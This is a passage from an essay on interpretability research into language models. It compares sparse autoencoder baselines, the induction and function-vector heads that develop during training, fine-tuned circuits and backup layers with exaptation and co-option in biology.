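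Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first made their artificial test more realistic by letting some of the 3,200 directions occur much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variation in the activations, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, even when right features exist.

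They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with part of the dictionary held at or near its random starting values. Their headline comparison shows little difference:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most successful of these baselines was not fully random, however, because it let each direction move as long as its similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it learns. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and fact editing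 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept recognition hardly declined, because with so many latents, some will match a concept by chance.

The same arithmetic may explain part of Paulo and Belrose's result. If two latents start from unrelated directions and both move this far towards the same feature, their similarity is only about 0.36, so they would count as different. Korznikov and colleagues observed that directions in ordinary autoencoders also tend to stay near their starting points. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap. But this can't explain most of the unmatched latents, because their partners usually had quite different labels.

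Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The result for fact editing is the most troubling, since that test is supposed to show that the model uses the latents. But before each edit, the researchers train a filter to choose which of tens of thousands of latents to replace. The filter itself may account for part of the edits' success, as a flexible alignment map does in other tests.

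In their experiment on "short", Chanin and colleagues ablated one latent, removed one direction from it, and ablated it again, without any such search. Their result is good evidence that Gemma uses a direction for "starts with S", even though the latent with that label was inactive at the time.

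## Attention heads that change jobs during training

Ablations like Chanin and colleagues' can show what a finished model uses, but not whether the same part once did something else. Biologists have a similar problem with feathers, which appear in fossils before the ancestors of modern birds could fly. But for some language models, researchers have checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. They can use these to see whether a component changed jobs, as Gould and Vrba's term "exaptation" would imply.

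A change of job is co-option only if something that suited the part to its old job also helps with the new one. A part can also have several uses at once, or be a backup that does a job only when the usual part fails. Experiments on a trained network can reveal multiple uses and backups, but evidence of co-option has to come from its training history.

### Copying a name that appeared earlier

An induction head helps a model continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, if a story introduces "Tobias Quill" and "Tobias" appears again a page later, the head makes "Quill" more likely to come next.

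The model does this with two attention heads in different layers. At "Quill", the earlier head records that the previous word was "Tobias". At the second "Tobias", the later head attends mostly to "Quill", because it follows a "Tobias", and copies it into the prediction. The model does not need to know the name, so this also works on random sequences.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, proposed that induction heads do much more than literal copying. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models with one to three layers, induction heads formed at the same time as the models became better at using context, and that removing the heads made the models worse at it. They argued that the heads also contribute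 substantially to in-context learning in large models.

### Two explanations of learning from examples

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other teams had discovered independently. The activations of function-vector heads encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for example, the task is to give the opposite, and the right continuation is "late". When researchers add those activations to a run on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still does the task.

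Yin and Steinhardt gave every head a score for each role. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 items and measured how much of its attention the head gave, at each repeated item, to whatever had followed that item the first time. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's activation over good prompts for a task, then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled:

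score = P(right answer with the inserted activation) − P(right answer without it)

If the insertion raises the probability of "late" from 3% to 8%, for example, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt.

They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model. In each, they took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

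That correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell most when they removed function-vector heads, less when they removed induction heads, and least when they removed random heads. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage when they left the top induction heads in place. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

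The two teams also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's error at the 500th word fragment of a text with its error at the 50th, to see how much the extra context helped. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

Part of the disagreement disappears once each side says which capacity it is explaining, as Cummins's account would predict. Induction heads contribute more to the benefit of a long context, and function-vector heads contribute more to learning a task from examples. But some disagreement remains, because the claim that induction heads are the main cause of learning from examples in large models already specifies the capacity, and these ablations count against it.

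### From copying to tasks

Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints from each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with the highest function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their function-vector scores rose. The heads that finished as induction heads had low function-vector scores throughout, so none had changed in the opposite direction.

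Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model learns induction first because it is simpler, and that induction is a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism that later replaces it. They also consider whether the heads that seem to switch actually do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention has to serve more purposes. They think this explanation fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that do little induction. But they admit that the first explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Each explanation could be true of some heads.

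The checkpoints are more direct evidence of a change of job than biologists usually get, but they don't show that the old job helped with the new one. Training might have overwritten a head's induction mechanism and kept nothing but its place in the network. Function-vector heads still have fairly high induction scores at the end of training, which suggests that they kept something, but the scores might also be high because the heads are in layers that suit both roles.

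Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads. A sharper version would repeat the training run with the same starting weights and data, suppressing induction only in the heads that switched the first time. If function-vector heads formed just as early elsewhere in the network, the earlier induction role was unnecessary for their development. If they formed late or not at all, that would be good evidence of co-option.

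Some heads may also have changed less than their scores did. The function-vector score depends on what later layers do with a head's activation, so a head could have encoded the task long before those layers could use it. Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, describes how an existing biological circuit could gain new functions this way, when other parts evolve to use its stored information differently. He illustrates the principle with an artificial network of 20 randomly connected nodes. Training adjusted only a formula for predicting an input signal from the nodes' activity and left the connections fixed. The formula predicted the signal well using seven of the nodes, which therefore gained a use without changing.

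Researchers could test whether a head already encoded a task at an early checkpoint by inserting its activations from that checkpoint into the finished model. If the model then did the task, the head had encoded it. The test would work only if the two checkpoints store information in compatible ways, which a similar experiment on fine-tuned models suggests is possible.

### An old mechanism after new training

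Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, investigated how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. A typical prompt says that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q and so on for seven boxes, then ends "Box F contains the". Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic were much better at completing these prompts than the original. Prakash and colleagues wanted to know whether the arithmetic training had produced a new mechanism.

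They first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the original Llama. They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only Llama's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
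| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and random sets of the same number of heads scored almost nothing. The old circuit therefore accounts for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy.

The heads also kept their functions. Some pass on the position of the right object in the list, and others use that position to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues showed this with interchange interventions. They took the position heads' activations from a run where the question was about the third box in a list and inserted them into a run on a different list, where the question was about the first box and the right answer was "document". If the heads carry position, the model should now answer "cross", the third object in the new list. The same heads had this effect in all four models.

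The arithmetic models had larger circuits of about 175 heads, which included most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. When Prakash and colleagues inserted the outputs of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into the original Llama, its accuracy rose to match the fine-tuned model's.

The mechanism became better at the job it already had, so this isn't co-option. It is still an odd case on the selected-effect account, because the arithmetic exercises contained no boxes, so the improvement in tracking boxes was a by-product of the fine-tuning. If the same heads also help the model keep track of numbers in a calculation, fine-tuning may have given them a second use without taking away the first. Prakash and colleagues studied only one task, so this remains to be tested.

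The machinery that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both ordinary sums and questions about months is a better example of several uses at once. Wagner (2020) notes that biological exaptations also differ in how much the part has to change. A forelimb had to change a great deal to become a bat's wing. Crystallin proteins only had to be present in the eye's lens, and some enzymes that break down one antibiotic can break down others with no genetic change. The shared machinery in Llama resembles those enzymes, but calling it co-option would require knowing which use came first.

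### Layers that make up for a missing one

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe what looks like a backup mechanism in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the answer.

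In the examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more than it had in the intact model. The effect was strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Suppose an attention layer normally adds 10 points to the score for "baseball". If later layers restore 7 of them, ablating the layer lowers the final score by only 3, and a researcher who measured only the final score would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

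The later attention layer changes what it does when the earlier one fails, unlike the duplicate units in the toy fire alarm, which each do the same thing whether or not the other is working. This isn't co-option, because the change happens within a single run and the weights stay the same.

Part of the recovery comes from later layers responding as they normally do, rather than from a backup taking over. Some late layers of ordinary units push down the score of whichever answer is leading, and they push less when the lead is smaller. An ablation that shrinks the lead therefore also weakens this suppression, which offsets some of the damage. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the recovery.

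It is unclear why a model would have backups, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. Researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 suggested that the heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off components. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component, and that training therefore favours networks that can compensate. If this is right, the later layer has the selected-effect function of a backup. If not, its ability to compensate may be a spandrel. In either case, on the deployment account, the layer has the function of a backup only if something fails while people are using the model.

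McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their results don't show which heads took over, but they are a reason for caution about Yin and Steinhardt's ablations. Removing induction heads may have done little damage partly because other heads compensated. The comparison with random heads only partly addresses this concern, since the model may compensate better for the loss of some heads than others.

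### Whether the finished network is enough

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who ignore how a network developed will find it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. For centuries, she writes, Europeans thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was glad to show hospitality. Without considering how cuckoos evolved, people could easily miss that the cuckoo had tricked the host. A network component might be a leftover that has lost its purpose, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had one. Saphra doubts that interventions alone can identify such components, because interventions often test only a narrow behaviour and may put the network into states that produce misleading results.

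She gives an example from her own research. Her team fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new data differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in a cluster, but the models in one cluster might just have been learning more slowly and would have reached the other eventually. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models moved to a better cluster.

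A claim about training needs evidence from training, but a claim about what a component does now can be tested on the finished model, because a network's response to an input depends on its present weights and not on how it got them. Williams and colleagues say that the field aims to find the mechanisms that cause a model's behaviour, and a component's present causal role is enough for that. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, found which heads matter for learning from examples by ablating heads in finished models, and their result would be just as sound without checkpoints from training.

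Saphra accepts much of this. She says that causal claims require interventions, and that researchers can establish simple facts from the finished network alone, such as which property makes a unit active. She advises repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work.

This advice is sound, and for some claims it is essential. To call a component a leftover, a researcher has to show that it was useful earlier in training and no longer is. For example, only checkpoints could show whether the extra circles in Zhong and colleagues' modular addition network used to contribute more than they do now. Training history can also suggest new experiments. If a head spent thousands of steps copying, it may still copy in kinds of text that nobody has tried.

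### One head in different contexts

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how to describe parts that do different things at different times. For example, neurons in area MT, a visual area in primates, signal both an object's motion and its distance, and they respond to both in the same way. Contextualists say the area's function changes with the context, while invariantists say it stays the same.

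Barack's *Context and Neural Function* (2024) takes a position between them by distinguishing the competence to perform a function from its performance. Someone who speaks French doesn't lose that ability while speaking English. Likewise, area MT can always be competent to signal both motion and depth, while its input determines which it signals. Daniel Burnston, a contextualist, has objected that only what the area does on a particular occasion helps explain behaviour on that occasion. Barack replies that neuroscientists want explanations that hold across many occasions, including some when a part fails to do its job.

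The distinction between ability and performance is useful for attention heads because a score measures performance. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction only on repeated random sequences. A head whose score fell might have lost the ability to copy and so changed jobs, or it might still copy in ordinary prose and have several uses at once. Measuring induction on many kinds of text would help to distinguish these possibilities, though a low score on every text tried would not quite prove that the head had lost the ability.

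Barack also thinks that changes in the surrounding network can change what a part is competent to do. If a head encoded tasks before later layers learned to use those encodings, then it gained a competence because of changes elsewhere. Competence to perform a function also requires a standard of success. Barack lists evolution, development, learning and control as possible sources of that standard, and learning is the obvious candidate in a trained network. But if training never favoured the later layer's ability to replace an earlier one in McGrath and colleagues' study, learning supplies no standard by which the later layer is supposed to do the earlier one's job, even though it can.

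### A complete record but no population

The comparison with biological co-option is most useful for thinking about how evidence is gathered. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, and can easily repeat their experiments. Biologists can't do this with the evolution of wings. In Scientific American's *Evolution Is an Opportunist*, the palaeontologist Mark Norell objects to calling the later changes in birds' and bats' wings adaptations, because they belong to a historical incident that nobody can test. Engineers can rerun a network's training from a checkpoint. Researchers still have to interpret the record, though, and Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory is now the complexity of training rather than lack of access.

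The comparison with evolution is weaker as an account of how change happens, because an attention head has no descendants. Training is more like one person learning new skills than a species evolving. Frank still treats natural selection and machine learning as two ways of learning, because in both, success feeds back to the parts of a circuit and reshapes them. That similarity is enough for co-option, which requires only that a part's old job influenced its new one, whether or not the part was passed down through generations.

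The lack of a population makes it harder to tell a regular pattern from an accident. Researchers can partly solve this by training many networks. The seven Pythia models all developed induction heads before function-vector heads, so the order is unlikely to be a quirk of one run. But these models come from the same family and differ mainly in size, so other designs might develop differently.

Biologists also disagree about whether co-option is a distinct category. Greger Larson told Scientific American that nothing was ever designed for its current use, which would make every adaptation an exaptation too. Joe Thornton replied that the distinction depends on whether natural selection produced the trait for the use in question. By his test, a head that training first shaped for copying was not an adaptation for encoding tasks when it began encoding them. Any changes training then made to improve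 that encoding would be adaptations. So even if these heads were co-opted, the term fits the start of their new role better than the later changes.

### Unselected abilities in simulated metabolism

Estimating how often parts have abilities that selection never favoured takes more than a few examples. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, measured this in simulated metabolisms, which are networks of chemical reactions that turn food into the substances a cell needs. They started with the reactions of the bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly swapped one for a random choice from more than 5,000 known reactions, requiring only that the network could still live on glucose. They made 500 networks this way, each after 5,000 swaps, and tested whether the networks could live on any of 49 other foods instead of glucose.

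Of the 500 networks, 96% could live on at least one other food, and the average network could live on 4.86 others. Glucose was not unusual as a required food, although networks that had to live on acetate could use an average of 9.75 other foods and those that had to live on deoxyadenosine could use only 0.1. Networks were somewhat more likely to be able to use foods only a few reactions away from the required one, but this explained only part of the result. Networks with more reactions could use more other foods.

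Five hundred networks are a tiny sample of the possible ones, so Hosseini and Wagner (2016) examined a smaller system completely in *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*. They considered every combination of 51 central reactions (about 10¹⁵) and ten foods. Of the combinations that could sustain life on glucose, 95% could also sustain it on at least one other food.

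The extra abilities don't always come from spare reactions. Hosseini and Wagner found 161 combinations of reactions that needed every reaction to survive on glucose, and 154 of them could also use another food. Of 76 combinations that needed every reaction to survive on acetate, only 16 could use another food. Adding five reactions raised that share to over 60%, so spare reactions make a large difference in some cases.

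Andreas Wagner argues that a new bacterium's ability to live on some common food may be only a by-product, though a microbiologist who discovered it would probably assume that it had helped the bacterium's ancestors survive. An interpretability researcher who finds that a component is useful for some task should be equally careful about concluding that training favoured it for that task. The researcher can at least check whether anything like the task occurred in training.

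The numbers themselves don't apply to neural networks. Barve and Wagner sampled at random from the metabolisms that worked, whereas gradient descent reaches some solutions much more easily than others. They also counted only potential exaptations, since no organism in the simulation needed the other foods. They assumed that every food could get into the cell, and their count depends on which foods they included.

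An equivalent study would train many neural networks on one task and test them on other tasks chosen in advance. It would also need to test untrained networks, because Luo and colleagues could read a camera's location from networks with random weights. Some of the abilities the study found might therefore not come from training.
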